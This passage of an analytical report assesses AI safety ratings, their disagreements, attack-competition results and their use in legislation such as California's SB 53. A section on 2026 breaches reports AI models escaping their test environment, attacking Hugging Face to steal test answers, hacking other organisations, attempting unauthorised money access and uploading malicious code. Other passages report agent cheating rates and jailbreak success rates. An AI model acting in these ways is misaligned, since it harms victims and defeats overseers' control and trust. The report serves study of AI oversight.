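The two overall rankings put the five companies in the same order, except that they disagree about whether Google DeepMind or Meta ranks higher. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead because its framework had more explicit commitments to modeling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary wording. They note that other assessments also credit companies for things like safety research, which they did not assess.

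A one-point lead is also easy to reverse by changing the weights. Google DeepMind scored 27% on risk treatment and Meta 20%. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total instead of 25%, and the other headings for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead Meta by 21.8% to 21.0%.

The two ratings agree on nine pairs out of ten, but they share some indicators and evidence, and the comparison covers only five companies. The correlation between their overall scores is about 0.87, where 1 means perfect straight-line agreement and 0 means none. The usual 95% range around it runs from slightly below 0 to 0.99.

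The two raters' governance scores differ much more, because they measure different things. Google DeepMind came third on governance in the AI Safety Index but last of these five in SaferAI's study. The index's governance score covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. In that study, Stelling and colleagues looked for written commitments to measures such as an executive risk officer, internal audits and board oversight. An official who wants a supplier with "good governance" has to decide which of these is relevant.

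Investors have had the same problem with ESG ratings, which grade firms on their environmental, social and governance conduct. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same firms. The correlation between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The researchers sorted 709 indicators into a common set of categories to estimate why the agencies disagreed. Differences in how agencies measured the same category accounted for 56% of the divergence, differences in which categories they included accounted for 38%, and differences in how they weighted the categories accounted for only 6%.

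The AI ratings differ mainly in scope, since SaferAI's study covers only documents and the AI Safety Index covers much more. They also differ in measurement. Both raters used SaferAI's indicators to assess safety frameworks but ranked Google DeepMind and Meta in opposite orders, though the companies' revisions of their frameworks may explain this. Weights seem to matter little at the top of the AI Safety Index, as they did for ESG ratings. The ratings have too few companies in common for anyone to calculate yet what percentage of the disagreement comes from each source, as Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon did for ESG ratings.

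They also found that a rating agency's overall opinion of a firm influenced the firm's scores in individual categories. The AI Safety Index could have the same problem if reviewers grade a company's governance more generously because they admire its research. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, which may mean that it is better in all five or that reviewers' general opinion of the company affected several grades. Each reviewer's grades would help distinguish these explanations.

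### Why model ratings give a different order

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker publishes results by benchmark, so the order of companies depends on which test an official chooses. On three of its tests, OpenAI's newest models do better than Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon (lower is better):

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
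| Chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with biological weapons | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Share of ordinary tasks in which an agent cheats | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.0% |

This order matches the AI Safety Index. But Whitehead reported that Google's models did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. A department whose agents will read emails from strangers might choose Google on this evidence, while one worried about agents that cheat might choose OpenAI.

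Even one benchmark may not produce a clear ranking of companies. In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2026) said that five Anthropic and OpenAI models had the lowest rates of cheating, between 0.7% and 9.5%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%, which is lower than that of at least one of the five.

An official who wanted to rank developers using the 56 scores in the Artificial Analysis Safety Index would have to decide whether to represent each company by its newest model, its most popular model or the average of all its models, and the choice could change the ranking. The test conditions also differ, because Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models, such as those Meta has released, without safety filters, but tests services such as Anthropic's with any filters they have. Testing without filters is useful to someone worried that a criminal might download a model, but it makes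 the scores less useful for judging how carefully a company runs its own chatbot.

The two model ratings are not wholly independent of each other. Gray Swan developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, and Artificial Analysis developed its list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from Gray Swan. Artificial Analysis sorts risks into five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, the way AI interacts with people, and bias. Gray Swan has five almost identical areas, which it calls general risks, and four areas of catastrophic risk (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control). If the two rank models in the same order, some of the agreement could come from shared ideas about what to test.

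Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control. Working with Gray Swan didn't protect NVIDIA from a poor result in Gray Swan's November 2026 attack competition, where NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break. But PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* lists Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board, and OpenAI does well on several of Gray Swan's tests. That doesn't show bias, but an official would have good reason to want another tester to repeat the tests.

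### What the raters cannot see

Raters can agree and still be wrong if they all depend on what companies tell them. The Future of Life Institute calls its reliance on unverified company claims a significant limitation. For example, it can't grade companies on how much they spend protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. It also warns that focusing on documents may lead raters to undervalue a company's safety culture.

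A company can also earn credit for a process that doesn't work. Stelling and colleagues describe a developer that defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities but sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Another developer could promise outside audits and then choose auditors with too little expertise. Both would score well on the relevant criterion. Companies also break their promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that better frameworks could substantially improve safety, but they acknowledge assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk.

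Model tests don't depend on companies' promises, but they cover a narrow range of behaviour. MLCommons uses single artificial prompts and doesn't test long conversations. It describes its grades as relative to other models available at the time, so a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk. One of the AI Safety Index's reviewers said its current-harms domain was not a fully representative assessment. The benchmarks miss harms such as wrongful deaths and psychosis associated with chatbots, and these are hard to attribute or compare between companies.

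### The breaches of 2026

Breaches by AI models were an early test of the grades. According to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a newsletter issue from the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, were responsible. OpenAI had removed their guardrails for an internal test of their hacking abilities. The models broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers. They had been on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed, and they also hacked other companies.

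Anthropic then searched its own records and found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations as early as April. One model had tried to access money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a software repository.

OpenAI and Anthropic had the highest overall grades in the AI Safety Index's winter edition, a C+ each. These incidents are too few, and involve too few companies, to show whether better grades go with more breaches or fewer.

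One reason is that companies differ in their exposure to this kind of accident, which can happen only if a company has a model capable of hacking and gives it the opportunity. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the most capable models, and both were running such tests. Suppose Company A runs 10,000 hacking tests and has three breaches, while Company B runs 500 and has one. Company A has more breaches but a lower breach rate, 0.03% compared with 0.2%. Comparing the real companies this way would require knowing how many tests each ran and how dangerous those tests were.

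Unequal disclosure makes the comparison even harder. The public learned of OpenAI's breach because a victim detected it. Anthropic found its breaches only when it searched for them, months after the earliest one. A company that never searched its records would appear to have had no breaches. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Anthropic's discovery, so its reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade without knowing about the breaches in April.

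The incidents suggest that an overall grade can hide the most relevant information. The AI Safety Index's existential-safety domain, in which OpenAI and Anthropic each got a D+, includes an indicator on technical controls to detect and prevent misbehaviour by models during a company's internal use. The Future of Life Institute also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before starting it on a large scale. Reviewers had therefore identified weaknesses in the relevant area, but their grades couldn't have predicted which companies would have breaches, because every other company got the same grade or lower in this domain.

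A model can also get a good rating even though it has caused trouble or later will. In late July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had attacked Hugging Face, had withstood FAR.AI's attacks. Both results can be true because FAR.AI tested whether outsiders could get the model to help them do harm, while in OpenAI's test the guardrails were off and nobody had told the model to attack anyone. A test of cheating would have been more relevant, and the Center for AI Safety notes that recent evaluations had found GPT-5.6 Sol especially prone to it.

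### How researchers validated crash-test ratings

Researchers answered the same question about car-safety ratings with records of real crashes. Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of Frontal Offset Crash Test Results to Real-World Driver Fatality Rates*, studied ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US organisation funded by insurers. In its test, part of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour, and the institute rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. After allowing for differences such as vehicle weight, Farmer found that drivers of cars rated good were about 74% less likely to die in head-on collisions than drivers of cars rated poor.

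Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010), in *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data*, compared injuries in two-car collisions in Sweden with the cars' ratings from Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards cars up to five stars. Compared with people in two-star cars, people in five-star cars had a 10% lower risk of any injury, a 23% lower risk of serious or fatal injury, and a 68% lower risk of death. The last figure is the least certain because deaths were much rarer than injuries, and its margin of error runs from 36% to 100%.

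Collisions between two cars are useful because they solve much of the exposure problem. Both cars are in the same crash, so it doesn't matter if one model is driven more miles or more often on dangerous roads. Researchers still have to allow for weight, since the heavier car usually protects its occupants better. Disclosure is also a smaller problem, because the police record fatal crashes whether or not a carmaker wants them to.

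These studies have weaknesses. Farmer worked for the institute whose ratings he tested, and Tingvall had chaired Euro NCAP. Results for groups of cars also don't guarantee that a particular five-star car is safer than a particular four-star one. But the studies give a government buyer reason to believe that more stars usually mean fewer deaths. No comparable set of incidents exists for AI companies, because there are far fewer of them, no police force records their accidents, and their products rarely face the same danger at the same time.

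### A validation study that could be run now

Public attack competitions come closest to putting every model through the same test, as crash tests do for cars. In Gray Swan's competitions, participants try to make models misbehave without being told the models' names. Its competition from 16 to 27 November 2026 attracted 4,508 participants, who made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 157,308 of them, or 2.8%. The most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, misbehaved in 0.3% of attempts, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did so in 11.4%.

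Researchers could use these results to test whether the AI Safety Index's grades predict this kind of harm. They would compare each company's overall score and current-harms grade from the summer edition, which came out four months before the competition, with the share of attempts that succeeded against its models. If the grades are predictive, attempts should succeed less often against the models of companies with higher grades. The study would largely avoid the problems of exposure and disclosure, because attackers tried to break every model and no company had to report its own failures.

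The researchers should publish their plan before they look at the results by company. The plan would have to say which model represents each company, or how to average several models. It should also treat open-weight models separately and adjust for each model's capability, as crash researchers adjust for vehicle weight.

The main problem would be the small sample. The competition tested about two dozen models, but every model from the same company has the same grade, so the sample is at most the nine companies in the index, and smaller if some of them had no model in the competition. With nine companies, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The study would have an 80% chance of finding a relationship only if the true correlation were about 0.8. Finding a correlation of 0.5 with the same probability would require about 29 companies.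 A null result from nine companies would therefore be weak evidence that the grades don't work. Repeating the study with later competitions would make each company's success rate more precise but wouldn't add companies.

A model rating would be easier to validate because its scores differ from model to model. Researchers could compare scores from the Artificial Analysis Safety Index with the results of attack competitions held after the index launched on 1 December. If 25 models appeared in both, the study would have a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.5. Models from the same company probably resemble each other, which would reduce that chance somewhat.

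Either study would test only resistance to deliberate attack, which is one part of safety. To find out whether grades predict breaches like those of 2026, researchers would need every developer to report how many tests it runs with models capable of hacking and how many of those tests end in an escape. Raters can request these numbers in a survey, but developers don't have to provide them unless a government requires it.

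## How rated companies respond

A company that gets a bad grade can answer the rater's questions, ignore them, dispute the method, sue the rater or change its conduct. Changed conduct matters most to officials who hope ratings will make companies safer, but it is the hardest response to trace to a rating because companies revise their practices for many reasons.

### Who answers the survey

Companies don't have to answer the AI Safety Index's survey, so participation is a simple sign of whether they care about the result. Cumming gives the number for Winter 2025, and the Future of Life Institute gives it for Summer 2026:

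| Edition | Companies graded | Companies that answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 5 | 56% |

The share of companies that answered fell only because the institute added Mistral, which didn't answer. Among the eight companies in both editions, the number that answered stayed at five, but the group changed. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered in Summer 2026, while xAI, which had taken part in every previous edition, did not.

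The five companies that answered the survey in Summer 2026 are also the top five in the ranking. Their scores average 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the four that didn't answer. The credit for answering can account for little of this gap. Answering is one of ten information-sharing indicators, so if a reviewer weighted the ten equally, going from an F to an A on that indicator would add 4.0 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.07, to the overall score. That is still more than Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer. The answers can also earn credit under other indicators, but companies with better practices probably have more to report.

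Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest at first, but that the survey was now affecting their internal discussions. He may be right, but his institute publishes the index, and the article quotes no company confirming his account.

The case that ratings influence companies would be stronger if a company did what the reviewers had recommended. In the winter edition, according to Cumming, reviewers urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among its users. OpenAI reported in the next survey that it had introduced new mental-health tests before releasing models, starting with GPT-5.3. But families had also sued OpenAI over deaths, and a lawsuit gives a company a stronger reason to act than a grade does. Meta's rise from D to D+ may also have had another cause. Meta published a fuller safety framework in April 2026, but the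 Future of Life Institute notes that several developers were updating theirs as American and European legal deadlines approached.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last the first time the index included it. In an AFP story published by NDTV, the company objected that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models. It told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts. Mistral's models are open-weight, so businesses can decide how to fine-tune and deploy them and add the safety controls they need. If Mistral is right, rating a model as released leaves out the safety controls that businesses add later.

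We can test this by sorting the index's 37 indicators according to whether publishing weights could hurt or help a company:

| Domain | Could hurt | Could help | No clear connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Current harms | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Existential safety | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Governance and accountability | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Information sharing | 1 | 0 | 9 |
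| Total | 8 | 2 | 27 |

Mistral's case is clearest on the indicator for protecting safeguards from fine-tuning. Anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away, so a developer that publishes its weights will nearly always score badly. The danger is real, though, so a rater has good reason to count it. The four benchmark indicators could also hurt Mistral if its customers add filters that the tests leave out. Watermarks are harder to enforce on a model that other people run. The indicator on risk treatment rewards control over access to models. Incident reporting is also harder, because a developer may never hear about incidents involving downloaded copies.

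Two indicators favour open developers. The privacy indicator gives credit for letting users run a model on their own machines, and the indicator on support for outside safety research gives credit for access to models.

A company that publishes weights can still do well on the other 27. Mistral could test for dangerous capabilities before release, hire outside testers, pay people who find jailbreaks or protect whistleblowers. Testing before release arguably matters more for an open developer, which can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Mistral could also publish a safety framework. It signed the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which call on companies to set risk thresholds and explain how they will stay within them, but the Future of Life Institute found no public framework. Such a framework is feasible for an open developer, since Meta's covers open-weight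 releases, including the risk that attackers retrain the model.

Six of the eight indicators that could hurt Mistral are in the current harms domain. Without that domain, Mistral would average between 0.26 and 0.40, which is still an F. If Mistral instead scored 2.7 in current harms, the minimum for Anthropic's B-, its overall score would be between 0.67 and 0.78, which could be an F or a D-.

DeepSeek and Z.ai, like Mistral, publish the weights of their most capable models, but they do better than Mistral on the same tests. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies, Z.ai's model scored 0.94, the highest of the eight models with results. DeepSeek's scored 0.78 and Mistral's 0.40, the lowest. Z.ai ranks fifth overall, ahead of Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which keep their best models' weights private.

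Mistral could make a better complaint about one of the benchmarks. Its model averages 0.67 on HELM Safety, partly because it scored 0.14 on BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ offers three answers to each question, so guessing would score about 0.33. HELM counts only exact matches, so the model may have been answering in the wrong format. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0.00 on BBQ, but its published average of 0.87 equals the average of its other four tests. Someone seems to have treated the zero as a missing result. The same treatment would raise Mistral's average to about 0.80, though Mistral would still have the lowest score on HarmBench.

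In its recommendations, the institute asks Mistral for a safety framework and governance structure, serious engagement with existential safety, and better benchmark results, but doesn't ask it to close its models. Mistral also told Axios that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. None of the 37 indicators measures that benefit, so an official who values it has to weigh it separately.

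### What transparency scores reveal about disclosure

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a longer period, but its averages are easy to misread:

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | 40.69 |

Stanford's researchers used the same indicators in 2023 and 2024, so changed indicators can't explain the 21-point rise in 2024. But in 2024 they scored more companies, and they asked developers to submit reports instead of searching for public information themselves. On average, each developer disclosed information relevant to 16.6 indicators that it hadn't made public before. This is good evidence that a rating can change conduct, since the companies published the new information as part of the rating process. It is evidence only about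 disclosure, because a company can describe its training data more fully without making its model safer.

The 17-point fall in 2025 coincided with new indicators and new companies. New companies alone can lower an average. If four companies score 60 each and two newcomers score 20 each, the average falls from 60 to 47 even though none of the original four discloses any less. To isolate changes in disclosure, researchers would have to compare the same companies on the unchanged indicators.

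### Pledges to pause

Promises to stop development restrict a company far more than disclosure does. The Future of Life Institute reported in Summer 2026 that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. All four had answered the survey.

Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a commitment to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards when other developers' models have already raised the level of risk, but it must acknowledge the change publicly, avoid increasing the overall risk of severe harm,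 and keep its safeguards more protective than those of the other developers. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid on its own pause commitments.

All of this happened after the first edition of the index came out in December 2024, so the prospect of a bad grade wasn't enough to prevent it. One reason may be the small penalty. Losing a whole letter grade in one domain lowers the overall score by about 0.17 (1 ÷ 6). Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, so it could lose a whole letter in two domains and still rank first. By contrast, a company that paused could lose customers and its technical lead. If companies all weaken the same pledge, their ranks also change little, which is a problem if executives care more about beating competitors than about the grade.

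The index may still have had some effect, because without it the companies might have weakened their pledges further or drawn less criticism for doing so, though nobody can test this. But officials shouldn't assume that publishing grades will make companies keep promises that are expensive to keep. The reviewers concluded that self-governance wasn't enough and called for external verification.

Reputational pressure also depends on the rater keeping its assessments current. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, which assessed what leading developers were doing to avert catastrophic risks, has not been updated since September 2025, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't give a reason. The institute had used the site's list of the companies' safety research as evidence for its existential-safety domain, and for the summer edition it had to add research published after the updates stopped. An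 official who still relied on the site would be judging companies on year-old evidence.

### When companies report on themselves

Surveys give raters information they couldn't otherwise get, but they also let companies describe themselves too favorably. This has become a large problem in US nursing home ratings. The federal government gives nursing homes one to five stars, based partly on inspections and partly on data the homes report about their own residents, including falls that cause major injuries.

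Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls for Quality Measurement on Nursing Home Compare*, checked those reports against the bills that hospitals sent to Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most older Americans. The homes didn't control these bills, which recorded 150,828 bad falls among residents from 2011 to 2015. The homes had reported only 57.5% of those falls.

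The study doesn't prove that homes hid falls deliberately, since careless record-keeping would also leave gaps. Either way, the gaps can mislead someone choosing a home, because a home that reports half of its falls can look safer than one that has fewer falls but reports them all.

AI raters have few records like the hospital bills, so they can check only some of what companies tell them. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said it can quickly withdraw a model worldwide, and pointed to a GPT-4o update it had withdrawn for flattering users too much. Outsiders saw the withdrawal, so they can partly check the claim. Google DeepMind said its payments to outside testers never depend on what the testers conclude. Someone would need to see the contracts or question the testers to check that.

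### Low marks for silence

If companies could avoid a bad grade by saying nothing, those with the worst results would have the most reason to keep quiet. Raters therefore have a good argument for giving low marks to companies that don't disclose their practices. Disclosure also has some value in itself, because outsiders can find mistakes in a published test.

Giving companies low marks for silence becomes fairer as more of the companies that test their models publish the results, because silence is then stronger evidence that a company doesn't test. Suppose six of ten companies test their models for dangerous capabilities and four don't. If five of the six publish their results, five companies are silent, and four of those five, or 80%, don't test. If only two of the six publish, eight companies are silent, and four of those eight, or 50%, don't test.

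Companies can also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A detailed report on a biological-weapons test could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI told the institute that some evaluators, including government ones in the United States and Britain, prefer not to publish all their findings. Chinese developers have to file security assessments with regulators, so they may tell their government things they don't publish. These filings are a weaker explanation for their failing grades in risk assessment, because no binding national rule in China specifically requires them to assess the extreme risks that domain covers.

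Companies don't always get better grades from the Future of Life Institute for being candid. Z.ai acknowledged that it hadn't commissioned any outside testing before release, while the institute found no public mention of such testing by DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. All four got an F in risk assessment.

OpenAI disclosed that its staff were using the model widely before outside testers had finished their work, and the reviewers criticised the timing. The grading sheets have no information on when outside tests took place at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so neither company faced the same criticism. OpenAI still came first in risk assessment, which suggests that its openness did it more good than harm.

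A rater could help officials tell secrecy from bad practice by publishing, beside each grade, the share of indicators for which it found enough evidence to judge the company. An F based on evidence for 30 of 37 indicators would suggest bad practice, while an F based on evidence for only eight would mostly suggest secrecy. Officials could then decide whether to demand better conduct or more information from the company.

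## Ratings in lawmaking and enforcement

Only legislators' and law enforcers' own records can prove that they use safety ratings. Three web searches for "AI Safety Index" together with "Future of Life Institute", two aimed at the US Congress and one at California's SB 53, found no official record that names the index. The count of confirmed citations is therefore zero, but this is a lower bound because the searches did not cover other ratings, New York, Illinois, the UK Parliament, the EU institutions or complaints by attorneys general.

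Public records also miss what officials hear in private. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senator Bernie Sanders was about to hold a closed briefing for lawmakers on the dangers of AI. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, was reportedly among the speakers. If he brought up the grades, no public transcript would show it. His invitation is evidence that lawmakers wanted to hear from him, but not that they used the index.

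### What officials cited in 2025

In May 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection held a hearing on advanced AI models. Its background paper, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), discusses companies' voluntary safety policies and whether self-regulation is enough. The paper names no safety rating, although the AI Safety Index had been grading companies on such policies since December 2024. It uses Anthropic's policy as an example, quotes two former OpenAI board members who doubted that self-governance could withstand the pressure of profit, and cites a KPMG survey in which 91% of business leaders called regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical AI use.

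The committee was willing to cite private organisations. Its paper cites the Future of Life Institute, but only for the institute's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, not for its ratings.

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written for members of Congress, cites Stanford's AI Index on the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. The AI Index tracks progress in the field and isn't a safety rating, but anyone counting citations could confuse it with the AI Safety Index because their names are similar.

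In December, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen testified before the House Committee on Financial Services. In *From Principles to Policy*, Branch (2025) criticised the federal government's purchase of xAI's chatbot Grok and cited news reports of its racist and antisemitic output. He didn't mention the Future of Life Institute's winter index, released eight days earlier. xAI ranked fourth of eight companies in it, so citing the rank might have weakened his case.

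The table lists three other cases. In 2023, Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* reported that a Stanford study would feature in a congressional hearing. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies. In September, the same California committee published an analysis of SB 53.

| Date | Body | Purpose | Evidence cited or expected | Level of use of a safety rating |
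|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | House Science Committee | Hearing on AI policy | Stanford's comparison of ten models with the draft EU AI Act | Unconfirmed |
| 27 May 2025 | California Assembly privacy committee | Background paper for a hearing | Company policies, expert statements, a business survey | None |
| 4 June 2025 | Congressional Research Service | Research report for Congress | Stanford's AI Index, which is not a safety rating | None confirmed |
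| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general | Warning letter to AI companies | Internal Meta documents and press reports | None confirmed |
| 11 September 2025 | California Assembly privacy committee | Analysis of SB 53 | A state-commissioned report, research papers, developers' own test reports | None confirmed |
| 10 December 2025 | House Financial Services Committee | Testimony by an outside witness | News reports about Grok | None |

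A citation in testimony would still be weaker evidence than one in a committee's own analysis, because it would show only that a witness found the rating useful. A reader would have to look at what the committee did next to learn whether its members agreed.

### A score against a draft law

The Stanford researchers scored ten leading models against 12 requirements in the EU's draft AI Act, with a maximum of 48 points, or four per requirement. Axios reported that BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face, came first with 36 points, or 75%. ChatGPT was in the middle. Anthropic got 7 points, or 15%, and the German company Aleph Alpha came last with 5.

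Anthropic leads the AI Safety Index today, which doesn't contradict the Stanford study's result because the two are three years apart and measure different things. Open models did better on disclosure, which counted heavily in the Stanford scores, while closed models did better on reducing risks. A legislator who quoted only the total scores would have missed this difference.

Lawmakers can use a score of this kind to see how much a proposed rule would change. If most developers already met a requirement, the rule would mainly affect the rest. If none did, it would force the whole industry to change, and lawmakers would have to ask whether the companies were unwilling or unable to comply. Lawmakers can't answer either question from a general safety grade, because its domains don't correspond to the sections of a bill.

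Kevin Klyman, one of the study's researchers, told Axios that providers often don't disclose how well their safeguards work, so outsiders can't tell how risky some models are. A low score in the study is direct evidence for a bill requiring such disclosure, but weak evidence for a bill restricting dangerous models, because a developer can publish very little about a fairly safe model.

Lawmakers would have had reason to treat the scores with caution. The Act was still a draft, so its requirements could change and make the scores obsolete. The researchers also argued in the same study that enacting the Act would bring significant positive change, so they were advocating for the standard they were scoring against.

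Axios wrote on the day of the hearing that the study "will feature" in it, which shows that someone expected the study to come up. Only the hearing record can confirm that it did and show how members used it.

Raters also use their ratings to argue for regulation. In *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, the Future of Life Institute's press release for the Summer 2025 index, Tegmark said the findings revealed that self-regulation wasn't working. He called for binding standards like those for medicine, food and aircraft. Low grades support the claim that companies fall short of the panel's standard when the rules are voluntary, but they don't show that a law would raise the grades or that higher grades would mean less harm.

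### Indicators without scores

California's SB 53 covers much of the same ground as the AI Safety Index. Its strictest duties apply to large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or plan to. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the committee's analysis of the bill, sets out the duties in detail:

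| Subject | What SB 53 requires of large developers | What the AI Safety Index's reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish a framework covering ten matters, and follow it | Quality of the framework |
| Outside testing | State how far outside evaluators were involved | Whether outsiders tested a model before release, and how |
| Internal use of models | Send summaries of risk assessments to the state's emergency services office | Technical controls that detect and prevent misbehaviour |
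| Incidents | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Incident reporting and serious incidents |
| Whistleblowers | Give staff who handle safety risks an anonymous channel, and don't retaliate | Whistleblowing policy and how the company treats critics |

The law and the index still assess different things. According to the committee, the bill sets no particular standard for what companies disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore meet its duty to publish a framework even if the index's reviewers would give that framework a failing grade. The company would, however, break the law if it ignored its own framework or made materially false statements about it.

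The overlap also doesn't show that legislators took the indicators from a rating. The office of Senator Wiener, the bill's author, said that SB 53 turns voluntary commitments by Californian developers into law. Raters built many of their indicators from the same commitments, and the Future of Life Institute also drew on existing laws. The bill and the ratings would therefore resemble each other even if neither drew on the other. To show that a rating influenced the bill, we would need a drafting note, a committee analysis or a legislator's statement that names the rating.

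The strongest link between ratings and lawmaking is the people who have worked on both. After vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. They published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and SB 53 adopts some of its recommendations. Rishi Bommasani, listed first among the report's authors in the Assembly committee's citation, also led Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. He had therefore scored companies on their disclosures before he helped advise the state on which disclosures to require. He was also a vice-chair of the working group on transparency for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

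The group's draft recommended transparency about how developers acquire data, their safety practices, their security practices, testing before release, and effects after release. Stanford's index covers similar topics. The shared author and similar topics make it likely that experience with the index informed the advice, but they don't establish that the group relied on any company's score.

SB 53 left out some of the advice, and doesn't require developers to disclose the sources of their training data. It requires every frontier developer, large or small, to publish a short report on each new model with seven items, including its release date, the languages it supports and any restrictions on its use. An official can check these much as Stanford's researchers check an indicator, by seeing whether the company has published the information, but omitting an item now breaks the law. Legislators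 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

SB 53 may improve ratings more than ratings influenced the bill. Raters can't verify most of what companies tell them, but large developers in California can now be penalized for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives them a reason to be careful about what they publish. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also warned that the reports developers publish with their models vary so much in detail that some models can falsely appear safer than others. More complete reports would help with this problem.

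Raters won't see everything that state officials see. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and the emergency services office must keep companies' assessments of internal use confidential. From January 2027 the office will report on critical incidents every year, but only in anonymous, aggregated form, so researchers won't be able to use those reports to check whether companies with better grades have fewer incidents. State officials could make this comparison because they will know which company filed each incident report.

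### Product grades and child-safety bills

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm falls outside this definition. Bills that address such harms usually regulate a type of product, so product ratings are more relevant to them than company grades.

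Common Sense Media, which assesses the risks of AI products to children and teenagers, has taken a direct part in this kind of lawmaking. It sponsored AB 1064, a Californian bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it, and SB 53 had three. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025.

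A product test fits the wording of a bill like AB 1064 well because one recorded conversation in which a chatbot encourages a tester to self-harm is enough to show the chatbot is capable of it. The test doesn't have to measure how often this happens, which would take many more conversations. But a legislator who wanted to claim that most companion chatbots are dangerous would need tests of a representative sample, and one estimating how many children the bill would protect would need data on actual use.

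Legislators would also have to allow for the rater's interest in the outcome. A group that campaigns for a bill has a reason to publish alarming results while legislators are debating it, and a company that sells to AI developers has a reason to rate them leniently. The best protection is for the rater to publish the prompts, the replies and the product version so that committee staff can repeat the test.

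Common Sense Media's sponsorship of the bill shows what the group wanted, but it isn't official use of a rating. Any member could have supported the bill without reading an assessment. Evidence of use would be a committee analysis that cites an assessment as a reason for a provision.

### Why leaked documents suited the attorneys general

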